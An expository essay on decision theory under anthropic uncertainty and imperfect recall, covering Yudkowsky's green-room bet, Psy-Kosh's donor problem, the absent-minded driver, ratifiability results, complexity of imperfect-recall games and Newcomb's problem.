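The entry for CDT assumes a penalty that Yudkowsky added to help causal reasoners coordinate, in which the experimenter destroys five paperclips if the green copies disagree. A causal copy treats the others' answers as fixed. If it expects them to refuse, refusing is worth 0 and accepting −5. If it expects them to accept, accepting is worth +0.6 and refusing −5. "All accept" and "all refuse" are therefore both self-consistent, or ratifiable. Lowering the credence in heads to 1/2 doesn't rule out the bad option, "all accept", because a copy that expects the others to accept would still rather lose 1 than 5.

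Now suppose there is no penalty, and a single refusal cancels the bet. If each of the other green copies accepts independently with probability p, a causal copy with SIA beliefs expects to gain 0.9 · p¹⁷ − 0.3 · p by accepting. This is positive only if p is above about 0.93. A copy that expects the others to keep to the plan has no reason to break it, even though it is 90% confident in heads.

This fits a result by Piccione and Rubinstein that Cooper and colleagues build on. When an agent's choice is linked only to the choices of exact copies, the ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with CDT and SIA. But compatibility doesn't guarantee that the copies will follow that policy. With or without the penalty, if they all expect one another to accept, they will accept and lose one paperclip on average.

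Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* argues that the credence of 0.9 is not to blame for such failures, using a game that involves no coin. Beauty wakes on three days, with no memory of the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. Nobody disputes that her credence should be 1/3 for each day. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two days, whichever it is. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing it today raises her total from nothing to $100. So a causal Beauty always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have paid $200.

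Conitzer proves that this cannot happen to a causal thirder in what he calls additive games, where each act adds its own amount to the total and does not affect later wakings. The green-room bet is not additive, because the effect of one copy's answer depends on the other copies' answers.

### Ten donors and no copies

The LessWrong reader Psy-Kosh pointed out that the copying is unnecessary. Twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red, and those with green marbles could face the same bet. The best-known version of Psy-Kosh's problem is simpler and uses donations to charity.

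Ten people who want to help the charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random as the "decider". On tails, the organiser picks nine. Each person learns only whether he or she is a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives:

| Answers | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
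| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which is worth $700, over "yea", which has an expected value of $550. Then one of them, Alice, learns that she is a decider. She was nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads, so her probability for tails is now 0.9. If the deciders all answer alike, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 · 1,000 + 0.1 · 100 = $910, and "nay" is still worth $700.

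One way to check the original plan, from *Zero-sum conversion*, is to imagine an opponent who loses whatever the deciders gain. The opponent does not learn who the deciders are and sees only an ordinary coin toss, so it values "yea" at −550 and "nay" at −700. The deciders should choose what is worst for the opponent, which is "nay".

In this version Alice existed before the toss, remembers the arrangement, and could easily not have been chosen, so she can't say, as halfers say of Beauty, that she was bound to receive this evidence. She updates as a doctor does after a test result, which requires no view about personal identity or being one of many copies. Ape in the coat applies this to Yudkowsky's argument. If the inconsistency was a good enough reason to give up anthropic updating, it is also a reason to give up Bayesian updating in general (or at least where the coin is an unknown mathematical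 fact, such as the digit of pi Yudkowsky used). Few people would accept that, so the inconsistency probably has another source.

EDT with the minimal reference class gave the right answer in the green rooms, but it can also give the wrong one when the deciders are not copies. Alice learns that she in particular is a decider, so she eliminates nine-tenths of the heads cases and only one-tenth of the tails cases, which raises her probability of tails to 0.9. If she also takes her answer as a sign of how the other deciders will answer, she says "yea". Yudkowsky's copies would face the same problem if the doors were numbered and the experimenter assigned the colours at random. A copy in green room 7 would eliminate the worlds in which room 7 is red and assign heads a probability of 0.9.

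Conitzer gives a similar example with a three-sided coin. On heads Beauty wakes once, in room 1. On tails she wakes once, in room 2. If the coin lands on its edge, she wakes once in each room. Pressing Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 per press if the coin landed on its edge. Always pressing Left is worth 2 on average, and always pressing Right is worth only 4/3. When she wakes in room 1, both SIA and the minimal class assign probability 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to the edge. The two rooms present the same problem, so an evidential Beauty expects to do the same in both. She values Left at 1/2 · 3 and Right at 1/2 · 4, so she presses Right. EDT with the minimal class is therefore safe only if an agent learns nothing from its choice about what it does on different evidence.

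The effect of Alice's update is easiest to see by splitting the advantage of "nay" over "yea" according to who decides, assuming that all ten people would answer alike:

| Case | Prior probability | Advantage of "nay" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Alice decides | 1/20 | +$600 | +$30 |
| Tails, Alice is one of the nine | 9/20 | −$300 | −$135 |
| Heads, someone else decides | 9/20 | +$600 | +$270 |
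| Tails, Alice is the one left out | 1/20 | −$300 | −$15 |

The total is +$150, so the group plans to say "nay". When Alice learns that she is a decider, she drops the last two rows, and the first two add up to −$105. Most of the case for "nay" came from worlds in which the coin landed heads and someone else had to answer. As in counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to an observation matters in worlds where it does not make that observation, though here other people provide the link instead of a predictor.

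Such a link is more doubtful for ten donors than for twenty copies, and a causal Alice does not assume one. If she expects the others to keep to the plan, "nay" is worth $700 to her and "yea" only $10, because a lone "yea" on tails reduces the donation to nothing. She therefore keeps to the plan even after updating to 0.9. But if she expects everyone else to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. A group of causal donors can therefore settle on either answer, just as the copies can.

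### What goes wrong in the sum

One diagnosis is that the updating agent counts a joint outcome once for every decider. SIA already weights each world by n(w), here the number of deciders, and an evidential agent then credits its own choice with the whole outcome they jointly produce. For the green rooms this gives 1/2 · 18 · 1 − 1/2 · 2 · 3 = 6, and dividing by the average number of deciders, 10, gives the +0.6 that made accepting look attractive. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the $1,000 for "yea" on tails is counted nine times and the $100 on heads once. Evidential thirders make the same mistake in Sleeping Beauty, and an evidential agent with many copies can make it when betting on the reading of an unreliable calculator.

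Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the agent might correct for this by dividing responsibility. A green copy would regard itself as responsible for 1/18 of a paperclip on heads and for half of the three-paperclip loss on tails. Accepting is then worth 0.9 · 1/18 − 0.1 · 3/2 = −0.1, so the copy refuses. For Alice, "yea" is worth 0.9 · 1,000/9 + 0.1 · 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 · 700/9 + 0.1 · 700 = $140. Each result equals the ex ante value divided by the average number of deciders, which is 10 in the paperclip case and 5 in Alice's. Dividing responsibility always restores the ex ante ranking in cases of this kind, because the n(w) in the share cancels the n(w) in the credence.

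Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, though he was not comfortable with the alternatives either. It is weak because the shares do not correspond to anything the agent causes or wants. If one refusal cancels the bet, a copy that expects the others to accept can prevent the whole loss of three paperclips by refusing, not just half of it. An agent that wants paperclips does not care how much of the credit for them belongs to it. The main reason for adopting the correction seems to be that it gives the right answers.

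One can also leave the payoffs alone and look at the evidence. "I am a decider" was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, but "someone is a decider" was certain either way, so it leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. If Alice asks what any decider should say, she is asking about a rule for the group. Nothing she has learned bears on that rule, since the group always knew it would apply to somebody.

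This diagnosis doesn't require Alice to give up her credence of 0.9, which is the right number for other bets. Suppose each decider could separately win $1 for the charity on tails or lose it $1 on heads. If they all accepted, the charity would gain $9 on tails and lose $1 on heads, an ex ante gain of $4. Alice would also accept if she used her updated belief. The difficulty is knowing whether to use 0.9 or the prior probability of 0.5. If she has to look at how the bet pays before she can decide, the ex ante calculation is determining her choice, and her beliefs no longer guide it in the usual way.

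### Picking one decider at random

A small change to the green-room problem tests all these diagnoses. Instead of requiring the green copies to agree, the experimenter picks one of them at random, tells it that it has been picked, and lets it decide for everyone. On heads, any given copy has an 18/20 chance of a green room and then a 1/18 chance of being picked, which makes 1/20. On tails the chances are 2/20 and 1/2, which also makes 1/20. Being picked is therefore equally likely on heads and tails, so the copy's probability for heads returns to 1/2 and accepting is worth −1. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the chance of being the person whose answer counts is likewise 1/10 on heads and 9/10 · 1/9 = 1/10 on tails. Every combination of decision rule and belief rule now recommends the original plan.

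All three diagnoses predict this. Each world has one decider, so there is nothing to overcount and no responsibility to share, and "I was picked" is now no better evidence about the coin than "someone was picked". The test therefore supports the view that the varying number of deciders causes the trouble, but it can't show which diagnosis is right.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz had studied a closely related puzzle. Three players with a common interest wear hats whose colours depend on fair coin tosses, and each can see only the other two hats. Before they look, the probability that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so the group is willing to pay a bookie $3 for a bet that returns $4 if the colours differ. Once they look, at least one player will see two matching hats, and that player's probability falls to 1/2. If that player then sells the bet back for $2,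 the bookie makes $1 whatever the colours are. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on hats*, link such situations to violations of what they call the Group-Reflection Principle. Here everyone starts at 3/4 knowing that someone will rationally end up at 1/2.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *The puzzle of the hats*, argue that the trap fails against players who share a prior and trust one another's rationality, though it appears to work. Suppose the bookie buys only one bet, from a random volunteer, and that everyone who sees matching hats volunteers. If all three hats match, there are three volunteers, so a given player has a 1/3 chance of making the $2 profit. If they don't all match, she is the only volunteer and is certain to lose $2. Volunteering is worth 1/2 · 1/3 · 2 − 1/2 · 2, or about −$0.67, even though $2 is a fair price by her own credence. Volunteering for the group's sake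 would be no better, since her offer makes no difference to the group when others would sell anyway and costs it $2 when she is alone. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2009), in *A Dutch book for group decision-making?*, compare this reasoning to strategic voting in juries, where a juror considers what is likely to be true if her vote is decisive. *The puzzle of the hats* concludes that credences and betting rates differ in a class of situations. Alice can likewise be 90% confident of tails and still decline to answer as if the coin had a 90% chance of tails.

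But the juror's reasoning helps only an agent that considers when its own answer matters. Suppose the experimenter collects an answer from every green copy, acts on one picked at random, and never tells the copies whose it was. A causal copy remains 90% confident in heads, but thinks its answer has a 0.9 · 1/18 = 0.05 chance of producing the gain on heads and a 0.1 · 1/2 = 0.05 chance of producing the loss on tails. It values accepting at 0.05 · 1 − 0.05 · 3 = −0.1 and refuses, whatever it expects the others to say. An evidential copy with SIA beliefs assumes that whichever answer the experimenter picks will match its own, so it still values accepting at +0.6 and accepts. If the experimenter told the chosen copy that its answer was the one that counted, it would refuse, although telling it would not change the consequences of each policy.

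## The absent-minded driver: beliefs that lead back to the best policy

The copies in green rooms can update on what they see and still keep to the best plan, as long as each expects the others to keep to it. This follows from a result in a 1997 paper whose best-known problem has one agent and no coin toss. The agent may face the same situation twice without being able to tell the first time from the second, and whether he faces it again depends on what he did the first time. His policy therefore affects his beliefs about where he is, and those beliefs affect which policy looks best.

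### The drive home

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. His policy is therefore a single number, the probability p of driving past an exit when he reaches it.

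He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value of the policy is

V(p) = 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

An agent without opponents rarely gains by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it can do so only if it may make the same observation more than once in the same world, a condition they call absent-mindedness. If each observation occurs at most once, V is linear in the probabilities the agent assigns to acts after any given observation, so some single act is at least as good as any mixture. For the driver, V includes p multiplied by itself, and it peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

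### Why he seems to change his mind

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. In the bar he decides to continue at every junction. When he reaches one, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, so exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 · 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he would have left at the first junction, so this must be the first and exiting is worth 0. That favours continuing, but if he plans to continue, exiting seems to be worth 2 again.

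The trouble remains if he can randomise. A driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two-thirds of his drives. Under SIA the two junctions get weights of 1 and 2/3, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. Now let him choose a new p, to apply at this junction and at any later one. From the first junction, p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second it is worth 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

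3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. Yet in the bar, continuing with probability 1/3 was worth only 1. His preferences have not changed, and he has learned only that he is at a junction, as he knew he would be.

If he had planned on 1/3, he would now prefer 1/2, and if he had planned on 1/2, he would prefer 5/12. A driver who planned to continue with probability q wants to switch to (4 − 3q)/6. The only policy he would not revise is to continue with probability 4/9. He would therefore revise the best policy, and the policy he would keep has a lower ex ante value of 32/27, or about 1.19.

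The calculation varies p but keeps the 3/5 fixed, although 3/5 is correct only if the driver continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier junction. Someone who really used 1/3 throughout would reach the second junction half as often, and would have less reason to think he was there. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in the standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, whereas being at the second junction does. One possible response they mention is to give up the usual practice of maximising expected utility in such cases.

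### Holding the other junction fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that planning in the bar and acting on the road involve different considerations, but deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, and he knows that he will reason the same way at the other.

He should therefore take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and compare the two acts available now:

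- Exit: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6

Since the two acts are equally good, so is every mixture of them, and he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he had planned to continue with some other probability q, the advantage of continuing over exiting would be (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). This is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative above it, so no other policy is stable. At q = 4/9, for example, continuing is worth about 2.15 and exiting about 1.23.

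This driver uses CDT with SIA. The table compares him with drivers who use other combinations, including the one who re-plans all his later choices.

| What he takes his choice to change | Belief rule | Stable probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| This junction only (CDT) | SIA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Every junction (EDT) | SSA, minimal class | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This junction only (CDT) | SSA, minimal class | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
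| Every junction (EDT) | SIA | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This junction and later ones | SIA | 4/9 | 1.19 |

With the minimal class, a driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 gives each possible drive its prior probability and splits it evenly between the junctions on that drive. He therefore assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction. If he also reasons causally, he values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he abandons the plan. The evidential driver with SIA beliefs double-counts the longer drives, much as the evidential copies in the green rooms overcounted.

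The stable driver still values his plan differently in the two places, at 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at a junction, an oddity that the computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out. The values differ because under SIA the longer drives, which turn out better on average, count once for each junction.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives an example in which the agent needs such a shift. With probability 1/2, a trip ends at A after one stop. Otherwise there is a second stop, which the passenger cannot tell from the first, and the trip ends at B or C with equal probability. At each stop the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at C. Before setting out, the passenger gives C a probability of 1/4 and would refuse a single $30 ticket. But buying at every stop has an expected profit of 1/2 · (−30) + 1/4 · (−60) + 1/4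 · 140 = $5. Under SIA, the passenger at a stop gives C a probability of 1/3 and values the ticket at $33.33, so the passenger buys it, which is the right choice.

### What a driver controls

The journal published the problem with a set of comments, most of which give some way to make 2/3 stable. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sort the comments by whether there is a planning stage and whether a driver at one junction can control what he does later.

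The economist Itzhak Gilboa rejects planning and treats the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. If both must follow the same policy, the equilibrium is for each to continue with probability 2/3. But Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no policy of the original driver can achieve, so the two problems are not the same.

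Halpern supposes that the driver reconsiders his plan only the first time he reaches a junction. He would then be certain he was at the first one, and his re-optimised policy would be 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. If the driver can infer from his wish to change the plan that this is the first junction, he should also be able to infer something from having no such wish.

Piccione and Rubinstein have a similar complaint about Aumann, Hart and Perry, who had suggested that only wizardry would let the driver control his action at the other junction. They ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that reveals nothing about the next junction, when he will face identical circumstances there. Their original statement of the problem does not settle how far his control extends, and they conclude that one can reasonably analyse the problem in several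 ways.

They imagine a program that works out the driver's policy at each junction, then lets him either follow it or replace the program with one that continues with a fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If the driver has always accepted the recommendation before, his expected payoff is 1.8 from replacing the program and 1.6 from accepting. This time he can control his later behaviour, so Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer does not apply.

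But the option to replace the program also changes what the best plan is. A driver who replaces it with probability 1/4 whenever he has the chance, and otherwise accepts, has an ex ante value of

1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 2/3 · (1/4 · 3 + 3/4 · 2) = 1.375

This is better than the 4/3 he gets by always accepting. The replacement works as a crude memory, because if it is running at the second junction, he behaves differently there from a driver who has just arrived at the first. So the driver at the junction is right to find fault with the plan of always accepting, and he could have found the same fault while still in the bar. The example shows that the answer depends on what he can control, but it doesn't show that updating and planning conflict once that is settled.

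### Ratifiable policies

The driver's calculation generalizes. Let h stand for a point at which the agent acts and o for what it observes there. P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under policy π, and F(o | π) is the sum of these probabilities over all the points where the agent observes o. F(o | π) is therefore the expected number of times the agent observes o, which is 1 + q for the driver. Under SIA, an agent that observes o assigns each of these points probability P(h | π)/F(o | π).

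Let Q(h, a) be the expected utility of taking act a at h and following π everywhere else. A causal agent that observes o then values a at

EU(a | o, π) = Σ P(h | π)/F(o | π) · Q(h, a)

where the sum runs over the points at which it observes o. The policy π is ratifiable if, after every observation that it might lead to, each act it might take has the highest such value. An agent that expects to follow a ratifiable policy sees no single act that would be an improvement.

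To connect this with ex ante value, suppose the agent moves a small amount ε of probability from act b to act a whenever it observes o. At each point h with that observation, there is now a chance of ε that it takes a where it would have taken b, which changes the expected utility by Q(h, a) − Q(h, b). The chance that this happens at two points in the same world is of order ε², so for small enough ε one can ignore it. Adding up the changes, each weighted by the probability of reaching the point, gives

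change in V ≈ ε · F(o | π) · [EU(a | o, π) − EU(b | o, π)]

If a causal agent with SIA beliefs prefers a to b, and its policy sometimes takes b, a small shift towards a would therefore raise the policy's ex ante value. No shift can improve an ex ante optimal policy, so every such policy is ratifiable. For the driver, the formula gives (1 + q) · (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) = 4 − 6q, which is the slope of V.

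The proof needs SIA for the weights P(h | π), which count every point the agent reaches, and CDT for the assumption that only one choice changes at a time.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that optimal policies are ratifiable. Taylor proved it again in 2016, for readers interested in updateless decision theory, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In Taylor's setting, the agent moves through a series of states and acts only on its current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. This covers the driver, and also counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. Predictors that work in other ways need separate treatment.

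Tewolde and colleagues, drawing on a working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, made the link exact in 2023. A policy is ratifiable if and only if no shift of probability between acts raises V to first order, meaning in proportion to the size of the shift. Mathematicians call these policies Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points. At these points, the graph of V is level or slopes downwards in every direction the agent can move.

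The result depends on each observation corresponding to a definite group of points, with no point in two groups. A driver who would recognise the first junction if he were there, but cannot tell at the second which one he has reached, does not meet this condition. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case of this general kind in which the best plan is no longer optimal when the time comes to act.

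### The matching result for EDT

A comment under Taylor's post derives a similar theorem for EDT with the minimal reference class. The agent's response to an observation o cannot affect whether it observes o. Updating on o therefore multiplies the value of every response by the same factor, as in Dai's urn example, and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent chooses the response with the highest ex ante value, with its responses to other observations held fixed.

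Every ex ante optimal policy passes this test too. Tewolde and colleagues compare the policies that pass it to the equilibria of a team game with one player for each observation, where every player receives the payoff V. The driver makes only one kind of observation, so he has no other responses to hold fixed, and his evidential reasoning leads directly to 2/3. He does have to consider mixtures, though, because if he compared only "always exit" with "always continue", he would choose the motel.

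The evidential test is stricter, because any policy that passes it is also ratifiable under CDT with SIA. If the agent never makes the same observation twice in one world, the two tests are equivalent. The theorem does not cover cases like Conitzer's three-sided coin, where the agent's choice is evidence about what it does when it makes a different observation.

### When a ratifiable policy is a bad one

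A policy can be ratifiable without being good. Suppose that at every junction someone offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip. If he plans to refuse and to continue with probability 2/3, he values that plan at 1.6 when he reaches a junction, so he refuses. The plan is ratifiable but has an ex ante value of only 4/3. Always accepting is worth 1.5 and is also ratifiable, since a driver who expects to accept at the next junction gains nothing by driving on. Both policies are ratifiable under SIA beliefs, so those beliefs don't determine which one he should adopt.

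Ratifiable policies can even be the worst ones available. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. The best policy is to continue every time. But always exiting is ratifiable, because a driver with that plan is certain that he is at the first junction, and if he continued just once, he would exit at the second and get nothing. Continuing with probability 1/4 is ratifiable too, because exiting and continuing then look equally good. Its ex ante value is 3/4 + 2 · (1/4)² = 0.875, the lowest of any policy.

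In these cases the agent would have to make the same change at more than one junction to benefit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which even a slight change of this kind would help. A driver must pass two junctions and exit at the third to earn 6, and gets nothing otherwise. If the driver continues with probability c at each junction, the policy is worth 6c²(1 − c). At c = 0 a single departure achieves nothing, so always exiting is ratifiable, although any c between 0 and 1 would be better and the best, c = 2/3, is worth 8/9. The gain from a small c is of order c², which is why the theorem has to refer to first-order gains.

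EDT with the minimal class avoids all three traps because the driver in those cases makes only one kind of observation. It can still fail when the agent has to coordinate its responses to different observations. Tewolde and colleagues describe a player who chooses left or right twice, the second time without remembering the first. Two rights yield 2, two lefts yield 1, and one of each yields nothing. A player who expects to choose left on the other occasion should choose left on this one, so "left, left" passes both tests. Raising the payoff for two rights increases this policy's shortfall without limit.

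Some problems do put a limit on the loss. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, borrow a method that economists use to measure how much selfish behaviour costs a group. Take some good policy π*, and let the agent adopt its response to just one observation while otherwise following π. Suppose that the value of doing this, averaged over the observations, is always at least λ · V_best − μ · V(π) for some fixed numbers λ and μ. If π passes the evidential test, none of these changes can improve it, so V(π) is at least as large as that average. Rearranging gives

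V(π) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · V_best

With λ = 1 and μ = 1, for example, a stable policy achieves at least half the best possible value. In the left-right problem, no useful λ and μ exist once the larger prize is big enough, because one correct choice earns nothing unless the other is also correct.

### How hard the best policy is to find

An agent that wants the best policy can skip these tests and maximise V directly, as an updateless agent does. With perfect memory, it can do so in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The task is much harder without perfect memory. V is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, and Tewolde and colleagues show how to build a decision problem for any polynomial of this kind. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

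One of their proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made up of many clauses, each involving three true-or-false variables. Chance picks a clause, and the agent must say whether each variable in it is true, one variable at a time. The agent sees only the current variable, and does not know which clause chance picked or what it answered before. It earns 1 if its answers make the clause true. Since it must give the same answer each time a variable comes up, a policy worth exactly 1 exists only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem, with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

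The results for a single agent show that stable policies are easier to find. Here, high accuracy means that the amount of computation may grow only with the number of digits required, while rough accuracy lets it grow with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

| What the agent looks for | Rough accuracy | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy (whether one reaches a given value) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
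| A policy stable under EDT with the minimal class | polynomial time, if the number of acts per observation is bounded | PLS-complete, with the same condition |
| A policy ratifiable under CDT with SIA | polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution, which an agent can reach by making repeated small improvements, though this may take an enormous number of steps. CLS contains the problems in PLS whose solutions are also guaranteed by the kind of argument that proves ordinary games have equilibria, and researchers believe it is the easier class. Because of the theorem about slopes, an agent can search for a ratifiable policy by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving uphill on V.

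In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues asked whether this counts in favour of ratifiability as a standard for choice. It gives an agent that cannot search all its policies a practical reason to use ratifiability, but only a weak reason to be satisfied with whatever ratifiable policy it finds. Deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given ex ante value is itself NP-hard, so an agent that stops at the first one has no easy way to check whether a better one exists.

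When a game has several players and one of them forgets earlier choices, it may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing their own. In one example, a footballer chooses a side before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If the footballer favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. If the footballer picks at random each time, the choices disagree half the time, and the footballer would do better to settle on one side. No pair of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach of changing one choice at a time to such games, and proves that an equilibrium of that kind always exists. EDT has no such guarantee, and Tewolde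 and colleagues show that deciding whether an evidential equilibrium exists is probably harder than any problem in NP.

### What a memory would be worth

If the driver could remember whether he had passed a junction, he would get home every time and receive a payoff of 4. That is three times what the best policy gives him without that memory. Berker and colleagues call this ratio the value of recall and ask what determines its size.

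Forgetting does not lower a lone agent's payoff if the agent never makes the same observation twice in one world and chance plays no part. It can then follow a fixed plan and work out anything it has forgotten. When observations do repeat, the loss depends on how varied the agent's responses would have to be. To get home, the driver must continue once and exit once at junctions that look the same. His best chance of producing that exact sequence is 1/4, which he gets by choosing each act with probability 1/2. Berker and colleagues' bound therefore limits his value of recall to 4, while the true value is 3. An agent that must go left five times and then right five times, with its memory wiped after each step, succeeds with probability 1/1,024 at best, so its value of recall is 1,024.

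Chance has a separate effect. Suppose chance picks one of n symbols, and the agent must copy it once while looking at it and again when it is no longer visible. An agent with a memory always succeeds, while one without a memory succeeds with probability 1/n. If a problem involves both chance and repeated observations, multiplying the bounds for each gives a limit on the total loss from having no memory.

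A better memory never lowers the value of a lone agent's best policy, since the agent can ignore what it remembers. But it can add bad stable policies. Once the agent can tell two situations apart, it may plan to act foolishly in one that it never reaches. The foolish plan does not lower the agent's payoff as long as the agent never reaches that situation, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Berker and colleagues remove such policies by requiring the agent's plan to be the limit of plans under which it tries every act with some small probability.

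When other players are involved, remembering can make everyone worse off. In their example, a customer named Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot, starting with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, Alice leaves with a little compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it can take all her money. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over has a reason to behave honestly throughout, because cheating might expose it too early, so Alice can trust it. A bot that remembers would behave well during the trial and cheat later. Alice expects this and doesn't invest, so both lose the gains from the investment.

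## Predictors, and whether one might be the prediction

An agent that uses CDT with SIA can endorse the best policy when only exact copies of it depend on its choice. A predictor is not obviously a copy, and CDT has a reputation for doing badly against predictors. One way to extend the result to predictors is for the agent to consider that it might be the prediction.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

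EDT recommends one-boxing, because an agent that one-boxes can expect $1,000,000 and an agent that two-boxes only $1,000. CDT recommends two-boxing, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split almost evenly over what it is. *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2009), one of whose authors worked with Newcomb, says that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

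Ex ante, one-boxing is the best policy, and randomizing does not improve on it. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 · p + $1,000 · (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

This ex ante value is evidential, since it is the expected value conditional on the agent having a certain policy. A causal planner might reject it. If the predictor works from the agent's genes, nothing the agent plans after birth can affect the prediction, so on a causal view the best plan is still to two-box. Cooper and colleagues adopt the evidential standard and ask whether a CDT agent could meet it by changing only its beliefs about where it is.

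### The simulation argument

Neal (2006) argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that a predictor this accurate would have to measure the agent's brain in detail and simulate the agent's decision, because any memory might affect the choice. Neal assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation is then a conscious being with the agent's thoughts, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

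If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose it gives this a probability of 1/2, and wants the real agent to have the money whichever one it is. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

1/2 · $1,000,000 − 1/2 · $1,000 = $499,500

Even a small credence is enough. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever the probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

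Aaronson reaches the same conclusion from a definition in his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He counts as "you" anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Someone could choose one box or two depending on whether the letters in a few childhood memories add up to an odd number. A predictor that could predict this choice could predict anything else about that person, so by his definition it contains another copy of them.

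The argument also answers a point Nozick made for two-boxing. He argued that a friend who could see into both boxes would always advise taking both, so the agent should take both without needing to hear the advice. Neal replies that if the agent is in a simulation, the friend may not be there. A friend who is there and understands the situation would advise taking one box.

The agent's best choice can depend on what the predictor shows the simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers different simulation schemes for a version with two transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor shows the simulated agent a full box, and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees a million dollars may then be the simulation, so it has a causal reason to one-box. Suppose instead that the predictor shows the simulation an empty box, and fills the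 real one if the simulation takes only the empty box. An agent that sees a million dollars then knows it is real and can take both boxes. It should one-box only when it sees an empty box.

The same reasoning supports paying in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulating the request, because the agent being asked for $100 may be the simulation.

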